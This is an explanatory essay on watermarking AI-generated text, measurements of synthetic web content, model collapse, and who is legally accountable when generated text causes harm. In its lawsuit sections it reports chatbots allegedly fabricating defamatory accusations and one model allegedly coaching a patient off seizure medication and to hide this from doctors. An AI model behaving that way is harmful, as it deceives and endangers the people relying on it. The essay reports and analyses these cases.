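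The warnings cut sharing of the false headlines they appeared on by 13.7 percentage points, but raised sharing of false headlines without warnings by 6.4 points. If these effects stayed the same size, total sharing of false headlines would fall as long as the warnings covered more than about a third of them.

Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, did not find the effect. When they put "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags on some headlines, they saw no change in how accurate people thought the untagged ones were. The effect may therefore be small or depend on how the labels look.

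A label saying that a text is AI-generated may matter less to readers than one saying it is false. Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. But the drop was a third as large as when a headline was labelled as false. Unlabelled headlines might therefore also gain less credibility from AI labels on other headlines than from "false" labels.

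Unlike all these labels, a watermark is also invisible to readers. Most people who read an unmarked article today don't know that a detector would find nothing, so they can't draw a conclusion from the missing mark. But they may mistake unmarked AI text for human writing if a platform starts showing detection results beside each text, or if they hear that the law requires AI text to carry a mark and assume they would have been told that the text was AI-generated.

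Readers would be partly right to trust unflagged text more. Suppose models wrote 500 of 1,000 articles. Without watermarks, the chance that a person wrote a randomly chosen article is 50 percent. If providers mark 400 of the generated articles and the detector finds 80 percent of those, it flags 320. Ignoring false positives, 680 articles remain unflagged, of which 180 are generated, so the chance that a person wrote an unflagged article rises to 74 percent. If providers mark 475 and the detector finds 95 percent of those, the chance is 91 percent.

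People who deliberately avoid watermarks, such as a fraudster using an open-weight model, benefit most when other people's text carries them. In the last case, only 49 generated articles go unflagged, and each looks much more trustworthy than it would have if nobody marked anything.

Pennycook and colleagues found one remedy, which was to also stamp some of the true headlines as true. Participants would then have shared only 26.9 percent of the unstamped false headlines, less than with no labels, because a missing stamp no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. The equivalent for AI text would be a mark on some human writing, based on evidence such as a record of drafts. That is much harder to arrange, because a person can type out a chatbot's answer. A platform could more easily display a result only when the detector finds a watermark, instead of presenting "no watermark found"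 as good news. Even then, readers who know that the platform checks every article may take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the text.

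## Information pollution: what the phrase claims and what has been measured

"Information pollution" is the claim that large volumes of false, worthless or unlabelled text damage a shared supply of information. The web-design consultant Jakob Nielsen used the phrase in 2003, long before chatbots, to describe excess words and worthless details, which make useful information harder to find. Later writers applied it mainly to falsehoods. Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, traces that use through a 2017 Council of Europe report on "information disorder" to the 2021 book *You Are Here*, in which Whitney Phillips and Ryan Milner write of "polluted information". Phillips and Milner focus less on whether an author meant to deceive than on how platforms spread the material and how it affects people.

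The linguist Emily Bender applied the idea to text from language models. In a 2024 talk, *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, Bender drew on her work with Chirag Shah that treats the web as an ecosystem, in which a "spill" in one place can spread to others. In 2023, for example, someone uploaded books of synthetic text to Amazon under the name of the author Jane Friedman. The book site Goodreads takes its data from Amazon, so the fakes also appeared on Friedman's profile there, and she had to appeal publicly to her followers to get them removed.

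Shah and Bender were especially concerned about search. When a search engine writes the answer itself instead of listing web pages, users have to trust it as a source rather than as a way to find documents, and they lose the context that would help them judge the answer.

Hopke wants "information pollution" to replace "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI content, because "slop" makes harmless cat videos and sexual deepfakes sound alike. The word "pollution" also brings to mind the energy and water that data centres use. Hopke's definition covers fake or altered AI content that clogs feeds, websites or printed material, whatever its creator intended and whether or not it is labelled. Such content would therefore still count as pollution if it were watermarked.

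### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "information pollution" combines three complaints about synthetic text: that it is false, that there is so much of it that it buries better sources, and that its hidden origin makes people trust all text less. Marcus, in *Information pollution reaches new heights*, is mainly concerned with falsehood, including false stories from the chatbot Grok. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers because of their volume. They arrived faster than volunteers could check them, which would have been a problem even if most had been right.

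Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, explain how trust could fall. An article's style and thoroughness help readers decide whether to trust it when thorough articles take a lot of work to write, but those clues lose their value when writing one takes almost no work.

Suppose 100 polished articles answer a medical question, and 90 of them are carefully researched. A content farm, a business that mass-produces pages to earn advertising money, then adds 300 equally polished articles without doing any research. The chance that a randomly chosen article is well researched falls from 90 to 22.5 percent, although the original articles haven't changed.

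Three hard cases show how far the complaints come apart:

| Text | Is it false? | Does it bury better sources? | Is its origin hidden? | What could a watermark change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate AI-written article without a label | No | Not by itself | Yes | People with a detector could find out that a model wrote it |
| A false article written by a person | Yes | Not by itself | No | Nothing |
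| A million worthless pages, all watermarked | Not necessarily | Yes, if search engines list them | Only from people without a detector | Search engines could filter them out |

Whether the accurate article does harm depends on what people use it for. Kane, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI*, are concerned about research that counts words in large collections of text to learn what people are talking about. A model's article distorts those counts even if every sentence in it is true. The word-frequency database wordfreq has stopped updating for this reason.

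A watermark addresses the hidden origin most directly. It can reduce volume only if a search engine or website acts on it, and it does nothing about falsehood. In the medical example, suppose the content farm's articles are watermarked and a search engine removes the 80 percent that its detector finds. The chance that a remaining article is well researched rises to 56 percent. But if half of the careful authors also had a model write up their findings, the search engine removes 36 of their articles too, and the chance rises only to 44 percent.

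### How much of the web is synthetic

Most text on the web predates watermarks or comes from models that don't add them, so researchers have to estimate from its style how much is synthetic.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. It estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. That share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. The share was 33 percent for pages entirely in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. It was 30 percent for addresses ending in .com and about 6 percent for those ending in .gov or .edu.

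These figures correct for the detector's errors. If a share p of pages contains AI text, and the detector flags a share d of those pages and a share f of the others, then it flags p·d + (1 − p)·f of all pages. Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Visokay and colleagues estimated f from pages archived before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text, and d from text known to come from models. On English pages, their main detector had an f of 4.5 percent and a d of about 72.5 percent. If it flagged 27 percent of such pages, the formula would put the true share at 33 percent. But d ranged from 66 to 100 percent across the test collections, so the true share could be anywhere from 24 to 37 percent.

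Their full model also allows for language, length and type of site, and gives a range of only 22.9 to 24.4 percent for the web as a whole. That range is probably too narrow, because the main detector found just 36 percent of the generated non-English test texts, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the tests did not cover. The second detector, meant to provide independent evidence on English pages, was hardly better than chance on them.

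The Pew Research Center found much less AI text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. They used the same archive and main detector, but did not correct for the detector's errors. If the two studies had examined the same pages, 10 and 33 percent could both be right only if Pew's detector missed about 70 percent of the AI text. Pew may have used a stricter threshold, since its detector flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021. The samples also differ, because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Pew's figure is probably too low, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 33 percent as settled.

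AI text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole, which still includes many pages from before ChatGPT. Pew found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The marketing agency Graphite examined 55,400 English articles and reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about 50 percent of those published in early 2026 were written mainly by AI, a share that had barely changed in a year.

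The synthetic share of the web can rise even while the share among new articles stays level. If 100 of 1,000 existing pages are synthetic and people publish 200 more, half of them synthetic, the overall share rises from 10 to 17 percent.

Graphite used three commercial detectors. Each wrongly flagged less than 2 percent of articles published before ChatGPT's release, and missed on average less than 2 percent of the test articles that Graphite generated. But Graphite did not test articles that a model had drafted and a person had rewritten, which are harder to classify.

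Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took monthly samples of new English-language websites from the Internet Archive and tested the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025, a model had generated or helped to write about 35 percent of the sites. Visokay and colleagues cite a much lower share for newspapers. An audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers found AI use in roughly 9 percent of those published in summer 2025, mostly at small local outlets.

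### Papers, reviews and encyclopedia articles

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of biomedical abstracts affected by language models without classifying individual texts. It uses words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. If earlier trends predict that a word will appear in 2 percent of abstracts and it appears in 12 percent, models probably affected at least 10 percent. By this method, at least 13.5 percent of abstracts from 2024 had passed through a model. The true share could be much higher, since a model can write an abstract without any of these words. The method also doesn't show whether a model wrote an abstract or only polished it.

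In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) used word frequencies to estimate that models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. Customer reviews are harder to study because many are too short for detectors. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used needs at least 50 words.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) set its detectors to flag 1 percent of articles written before the models behind ChatGPT appeared. They flagged more than 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. This figure and those for papers and reviews are about two years old, and the shares are probably higher now.

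Watermarks could make such estimates more reliable. If Google or Anthropic ran its detector on each new Common Crawl snapshot, it could report the minimum share of text that came from its own models, with a false positive rate that does not depend on writing style. The count would miss heavily edited text and text from models without watermarks, so style-based estimates would still be needed.

### Has the web become worse?

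*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats an estimate that AI could generate or assist with 90 percent of online content by 2026. The measured share of web pages is far lower, but even an accurate share would not show how much harm the text does.

Dolezal and colleagues tested several supposed harms of AI text by checking whether they increased as its share rose from month to month. In their survey, about three-quarters of American adults believed they were encountering more false information as AI text spread. False statements on the websites did not increase significantly with the share of AI text, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19), which could easily be chance.

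The study did find that websites had become more alike in content. On a measure of similarity in meaning, AI pages resembled one another 33 percent more than other pages did. AI pages were also much more cheerful. The share of AI text rose fairly steadily, so anything else that changed gradually would correlate with it. The direct comparison between AI pages and other pages is therefore better evidence than the monthly trends. The study had fewer than three years of monthly data, so it could have missed a modest increase in falsehoods. An average over all websites is also weak evidence about a particular subject such as medicine.

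There is little evidence so far that synthetic pages bury better ones in search results. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6 percent in the most-linked. The least-linked sites include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Even if a model wrote their pages, they are unlikely to displace a better source. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), an earlier Graphite study found that people had written 86 percent of the articles in search results. Even without watermarks, search engines seem to be filtering out much of the synthetic text, though they may also be hiding good pages from little-known sites.

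Places that rely on people to check submissions are more exposed, as Stack Overflow found. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) describes a similar problem in research, where AI makes it easy to produce text, figures and citations that are partly or wholly false and hard to detect.

### Training models on generated text

Synthetic text might also harm later language models, which learn largely from the web. The computer scientist Dan Klein told Axios that today's models are smart because of what people wrote without AI help. Generated text can also enter training data through the paid online workers who help prepare it. Scientific American reported in 2023 that about a third of 46 summaries by such workers showed signs of ChatGPT use.

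In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. The models became worse at predicting real text, a decline researchers call model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

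Rare information disappears first when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose one page in 1,000 of that output mentions a certain disease, and the next model is trained on 1,000 pages. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37 percent. If that happens, the new model cannot learn about the disease, and neither can any model trained only on its output. Common subjects survive, so the text becomes more uniform.

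Developers do not normally throw away all human text between one model and the next. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with keeping it and adding the new. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first. The total is therefore proportional to

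1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. However many generations follow, the error stays below 1.64 times its original level. Experiments with small language models and image generators also showed no collapse when the original data remained. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping 10 percent of the original data prevented most of the decline.

Researchers have since disagreed about how reassuring this is. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed for simplified models that even a small fixed share of synthetic data, such as 1 percent, can prevent a larger training set from improving the result. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in the research and argued that the worst predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding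 all the real data. Both can be right, because a model may stop benefiting from more data without getting much worse. Dolezal and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know whether models decline when the synthetic text comes from many different models, as it does on the web. Language models have improved greatly while the share of synthetic text has grown, so any harm so far has been smaller than the gains from other sources.

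### Watermarks as a filter for training data

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pages, of which 240 contain AI text, as in the August 2026 estimate. If half of the 240 carry a watermark that the developer can test for, and the detector finds 80 percent of those, the filter removes 96 of them. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it also removes about 9 of the 880 pages without a testable watermark. The share of pages with AI text falls from 24 to about 16 percent. If the developer had only one company's key, the reduction would be much smaller. The Code's February 2027 deadline for making detectors work together could help, but only if developers could check billions of pages cheaply.

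Developers also have pages from before 2022, which contain almost no AI text. Kane and colleagues compare them to steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Physicists use that steel in sensitive instruments because it is free of radioactive contamination. But old pages contain nothing about recent events, so the filter would be most useful for new pages.

Developers may not want to remove all synthetic text, because an accurate translation or a clear explanation could be better training material than a careless page by a person. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result also suggests that keeping the human text matters more than excluding every synthetic page. Developers could use watermarks to limit the share of synthetic text in the training data, and judge the quality of each page separately.

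### Is "pollution" a fair word?

One objection to the word "pollution" is that it treats machine text as waste before anyone has examined it. Dolezal and colleagues, who found some of the harms described above, argue that AI text is not inherently bad. They say it can summarise complicated documents, bring knowledge to speakers of languages with little material online, and help people join public discussion in a second language. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, is similarly cautious and proposes studying how significant the effects of slop are before deciding what to do about the harmful ones.

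Some critics regard nearly all AI-generated text as waste. Bender (2023) argued in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* that the technology had almost no appropriate uses, because language models imitate language without understanding it. But an accurate summary can help a reader whether or not the model understood it, so this argument does not show that the text is worthless.

A better defence of the word is that something useful can still pollute. Fertiliser increases a farmer's harvest but damages the lake it washes into. Similarly, a programmer might save an hour by posting a chatbot's answer on Stack Overflow, but a volunteer then has to spend an hour checking it. "Pollution" is a reasonable name for that burden, because it falls on someone who had no say in it.

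On this view, the same technology pollutes in some uses and not in others. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* contrasts a professional, whose knowledge AI complements, with a content farm that has no expertise and uses AI to mass-produce plausible health advice. Machine translation, similarly, can bring good material to people who could not otherwise read it, but Mitra and colleagues cite a study which found that low-quality pages were more likely than good ones to be machine-translated into less widely used languages, probably to earn advertising money.

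## Who should answer for synthetic text

When a synthetic text harms someone, "accountability" can mean four things. Traceability means being able to find out which system produced the text. Attribution connects the text to the people who requested, edited or published it. Answerability is a duty to explain how the text came about and to correct it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the harm.

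Suppose a freelance writer asks a chatbot for an article about painkillers and sells it to a health website. The 800-token article gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 8 grams, twice the usual limit. A reader takes that much for several days and suffers liver damage.

| | Question in this case | What a watermark contributes | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Which company's model worked on the article? | Good evidence, if the watermark survives and the company runs its detector | The freelancer's chat history, the company's logs |
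| Attribution | Who asked for the article, and who put it online? | Nothing | Account records, emails, invoices |
| Answerability | Who has to explain the 8 grams and correct them? | Nothing | A law, a contract or a professional rule |
| Liability | Who pays for the reader's treatment? | Nothing directly | A legal ground, and proof that the article caused the harm |

Even the traceability is partial, since the watermark would probably disappear if the freelancer had another model reword the article. *The Ghost in the Text*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, calls Claude's watermark "a compliance artifact, not a provenance tool", which is too harsh for an unedited article of this length.

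But no flag can show where the 8 in the dose came from, because the watermark would look the same whether the model made the mistake, the freelancer asked for an exaggerated dose, or the website's editor typed 8 instead of 4. Only the prompt and the model's original answer would show which happened.

Edwards compares a watermark to the record of a car's registered keeper, who may not have been driving when the accident happened. British law separately requires the keeper to tell the police who was driving. The EU's marking rules contain no such duty for AI companies, so identifying the freelancer would normally take a court order.

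### The case for holding providers responsible

In March 2023 an open letter calling for a pause in AI research cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that the four agreed with the letter about watermarks. According to *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), they also wanted companies to bear the burden of making generative systems safe, and builders to be accountable for what the systems produce.

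In Fastmail's podcast *Exploring AI with Emily M. Bender*, Bender said she wanted companies to mark synthetic text at the source, so that readers could filter it out as an ad blocker filters advertisements. Her "dream" regulation would make anyone who sets up a text generator accountable for its output "as if they had said it themselves". Some developers will always refuse to mark their text, but Bender argued that this does not excuse the rest, just as one oil company's spill does not entitle the others to spill.

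The best argument for holding the provider responsible is that it has the most control over the model. The provider can test the model's answers about medicines, retrain the model or make it add warnings. If the model tends to get a dose wrong, one correction by the provider can prevent the error in thousands of articles.

The best objection to Bender's rule is that the company does not know what a text is for. The 8 grams could be a poisoner's line in a novel or a deliberate mistake in a quiz for pharmacy students, and a literal reading of the rule would make the company answer for those too. The rule could also lead companies to refuse useful requests. Suppose an answer to a medical question is, on average, worth €2 to the user, earns the company 2 cents and causes 5 cents of harm. The answers do far more good than harm, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose 3 cents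 on each one. Unless it could raise its prices, it would do better to refuse. This is a reason to limit liability to errors that a company could reasonably have prevented, but not to exempt companies altogether.

### Publishers and users

Others would hold the publisher responsible. The health website chose to publish the article, earned money from it and could have checked the dose against a package leaflet in a minute. The EU's labelling duty relies on the same idea, since it exempts text that a responsible editor has reviewed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to document these reviews, because an informal one is hard to rely on later. But the exemption only removes the duty to label the text. National law determines whether the publisher has to compensate an injured reader.

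A publisher may also be anonymous, bankrupt or in another country. When a chatbot answers a reader directly, the only publisher is the company that runs it. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) describes such a case. The parents of Bowen Wan allege that, before she died, a ChatGPT model generated a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and instructions to hide it from her doctors.

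A third view is that the user is the author and the company only supplies a tool. Nobody blames the maker of a word processor for a libel that someone types on it. This comparison is persuasive if the freelancer asked for a false dose, but much weaker if the question was honest, because a word processor never supplies a dose its user did not type. In the account Wan's parents give, the user was the victim of the text.

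Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, worries that accountability becomes diffuse when prompters, model trainers and creators of training data all contribute to a text. The freelancer can blame the model, and the company can blame the freelancer for not checking. But several people can be responsible for the same harm, and courts often have to divide responsibility among them. Dividing it according to who could have prevented the error would be sensible. Both the provider and the website had a chance to catch a wrong dose if the model gave it in reply to an honest question, but the provider had no such chance if the editor mistyped it.

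### Lawsuits in the United States

In May 2025, a Georgia court issued the first important American ruling on a provider's liability for synthetic text, rejecting the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) explain in *AI Litigation Roundup* that the court did not think a reader could reasonably take the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's disclaimers. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent, because the company had worked to reduce such errors. Ryan and colleagues consider the ruling narrow, since the journalist knew the story was false and never repeated it.

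Later plaintiffs have stronger facts. An AI overview in Google's search results showed people a false claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company tried and failed to correct the error using Google's tools, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Wolf River is asking for more than $100 million. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

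In July a Delaware judge let activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google proceed over statements by its former chatbot Bard, including false accusations of sexual assault. The judge applied ordinary precedents and did not find Google liable, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes the judge on "a new frontier for defamation law". A month earlier, Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) concluded that early AI defamation suits were struggling, especially where the company had used disclaimers or the plaintiff could not prove harm.

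People who suffer physical harm usually sue on a different ground, that the chatbot is a defective product. California has combined roughly a dozen such suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, and Ryan and colleagues report that courts have let several product claims past the first stage. In the suit closest to the painkiller example, described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

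Section 230, a 1996 US law, could still protect some AI companies. Under it, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", which is why a forum is generally not liable for its users' posts. But anyone who helped create or develop the information also counts as its provider. A company therefore seems to be unprotected when its chatbot composes a false accusation, and more likely to be protected when the chatbot quotes a web page word for word. Courts have not settled this, partly because companies have not always tried the defence. Microsoft did not raise it when Jeffery Battle sued the company over search results that confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name.

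### German rulings on AI overviews

A German court has gone further than the American ones. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false statements about two related publishing companies. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam". An AI overview answered that search with "yes" and described dishonest sales methods. It also linked the publishers to unrelated firms, although none of the web pages it cited did so.

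Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and therefore had to act only when someone notified it of an obvious violation, as with ordinary search results. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in no source. Google could also compare an overview with its sources without contacting the websites. The publishers could not sue those websites because the websites had never made the false claims. A rule limited to obvious violations would therefore leave some victims with no remedy.

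Google's lawyers also said users know they should check AI answers. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, whose publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

Google did not accept that the overviews had appeared, and the court relied on emails with copies attached and a printout of a results page. A watermark could help in such a dispute, but only if someone other than Google could test for it.

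The Munich ruling holds Google liable but does not make it pay compensation. The publishers had asked only for an order to stop, which does not require proof of fault under German law. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. It reasoned that users understand the overviews as summaries of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement would encourage excessive blocking. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a false accusation can be Google's own statement without being its advertising. Vetrugno's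 *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) groups decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm with the Munich ruling. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question.

### What EU product liability law covers

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI under national laws that require fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who sues the health website for failing to check the dose therefore still depends on national law.

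The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

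The new directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| Harm from a generated text | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Liver damage from a wrong dose | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Family photos that a user deletes by following faulty instructions | Yes, as lost private data |
| A damaged reputation | No |
| Savings lost through false investment advice | No |
| A company's cancelled contracts | No |
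| Search results full of worthless articles | No |

Walters, Wolf River and the Munich publishers would all get nothing under these rules. Even the reader with liver damage may get nothing, because the directive's recitals say that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

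The painkiller article looks much like that newspaper column, so a product claim against the website would probably fail. The reader could instead argue that the chatbot was defective software, but the provider would reply that its answers are information. Someone who asked the chatbot for the dose directly would have a better case, because the software is meant to answer questions. If the freelancer had used an open-weight model that its developer released free of charge and outside any business, the directive would not apply to that developer.

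### The free-speech objection

Holding people liable for what a text says can discourage them from publishing useful texts as well as harmful ones. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled in a case about *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two readers had followed the book's advice, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them, partly to avoid inhibiting people who share ideas. The same precedent might protect the seller of the AI-generated mushroom-foraging guides on Amazon that Bender described.

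The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. A chatbot works like a chart when it gives a dose to someone holding a bottle of pills, and like a book when it sets out the arguments about drug policy. The free-speech objection is therefore strong for opinions and arguments but weak for specific instructions that someone could have checked.

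American courts have not decided how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers chatbot output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a user's suicide, a Florida federal court refused to treat such output as categorically protected speech. The companies being sued later settled. In another suit, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

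Another objection to compulsory marking is that the state may not force people to say things. One reply comes from American disclosure law. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that clients might still owe court costs. It accepted compulsory disclosures in advertising if they are factual and uncontroversial, help to prevent deception and are not too burdensome. A notice that a model generated a text would state a plain fact, and a watermark adds no words to the text. But the 1985 rule concerned advertising, so it would be a weaker defence of a law that made novelists or campaigners announce their use of AI.

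A watermark could still restrict speech if platforms acted on it. Edwards fears that automated moderation will treat a mark, or even its absence, as a sign that a text is unlawful or untrue. She cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform had yet begun to filter content by watermark.

### Watermarks that identify the user

A watermark that identified the user would show who generated a text, which present watermarks do not. The Scholarly Kitchen describes a similar method on paper. In 2017, tiny tracking dots added by a printer helped investigators trace a leaked intelligence report to the contractor Reality Winner, who was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

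A provider could do this with text by giving each user a separate key. With a billion users, it would test the painkiller article against a billion keys. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the keys of about 10 million innocent users would match. To keep the chance of any false match to about 1 percent, the provider would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100 billion for each key. If the signal were as strong as in OpenAI's psychology passages and the scores followed a bell curve, the provider would identify the user from the unedited 800-token article about a third of the time, and from a 2,000-token article almost always.

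Anthropic says its watermark does not identify users, and the published version of Google's does not either. The Scholarly Kitchen found no indication that Anthropic tracks users through its watermark but saw no technical obstacle to it. Outsiders could partly check Anthropic's claim by sending the same prompts from several accounts. If the watermark's key depended on the account, each account's answers would favour different words.

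Providers can already identify some users by searching their logs, and a court can order them to do so. A provider can delete its logs, but an identifying mark would last as long as the text. The mark would also mainly expose people who had no reason to hide or did not know how. A fraudster could avoid it by using an open-weight model, while an employee who asked a chatbot to polish a complaint about unsafe working conditions might lose their anonymity. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in 1995, so a US law requiring such marks would probably face a serious challenge. For an ordinary chatbot, the loss of privacy looks much larger than the gain in accountability.

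Srivastava proposes letting people vouch for a text instead, through what he calls "proof of interaction". An editor who has checked the painkiller article would sign it digitally, and readers could see that a particular person had taken responsibility. Cryptography could confirm that someone had edited the text without revealing the edits. People could fake the editing, and Srivastava concedes that the records might threaten users' privacy. But if signing stayed voluntary, only those who wanted readers to trust them would have to give up their anonymity.

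## Environmental liability as a model

A factory that pours waste into a river saves money, while people downstream lose their fish and clean water. Economists call a cost like this an externality, because it falls on people who took no part in the transaction. Environmental law tries to shift the cost back to the factory, and several writers want the law to treat synthetic text in the same way. Their argument has four steps:

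1. Cheap synthetic text imposes costs on people who neither sold nor bought it.
2. The companies and publishers that profit from the text do not bear those costs.
3. Environmental law makes parties in that position pay.
4. Information law should do the same.

The first two steps are clearly true in some places. HaystackID's *Law Professors Propose a Three-Part Test for What Counts as AI Slop* describes a well-documented case. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data-transfer program, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In 2025 the share of reports that described a real flaw fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent, so the average number of reports the volunteers had to read to find one real flaw rose from fewer than seven to more than twenty. They ended the rewards in January 2026. Curl's founder blamed a surge of AI-generated reports, though his figures do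 not separate those from bad reports written by people.

The law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog base their definition of "slop" on this transfer of work. In a draft from September 2026, they define slop as output that takes little effort to produce, burdens its recipients and tends to degrade the field it enters. The definition doesn't depend on polish, so it-covers a well-written report that nobody takes responsibility for but excludes a clumsy, sincere first draft.

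The move from the third step to the fourth is harder to defend, because it works only if synthetic text resembles pollution in the ways that make environmental law work. *Big Data Is Not Big Oil* (Scholz, 2020) argues that the popular comparison of personal data with oil fails in both logic and law, partly because the two have different properties.

### Who makes the comparison

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 essay for The New York Times. The essay called for a law requiring the major AI companies to build statistical watermarks into their output, as Hoel explained in *How The New York Times beat me*. In *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI*, he had already compared publishing low-quality AI content for profit with polluting a river to gain a competitive edge.

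In the WBUR radio interview *How AI is polluting our culture* (2024), Hoel described culture as a commons, a resource that everyone uses and nobody owns. People once thought the natural environment was too big to damage, and Hoel believes they are now making the same mistake about culture. In the interview, the proposed law was called the "Clean Internet Act", after the US Clean Air Act.

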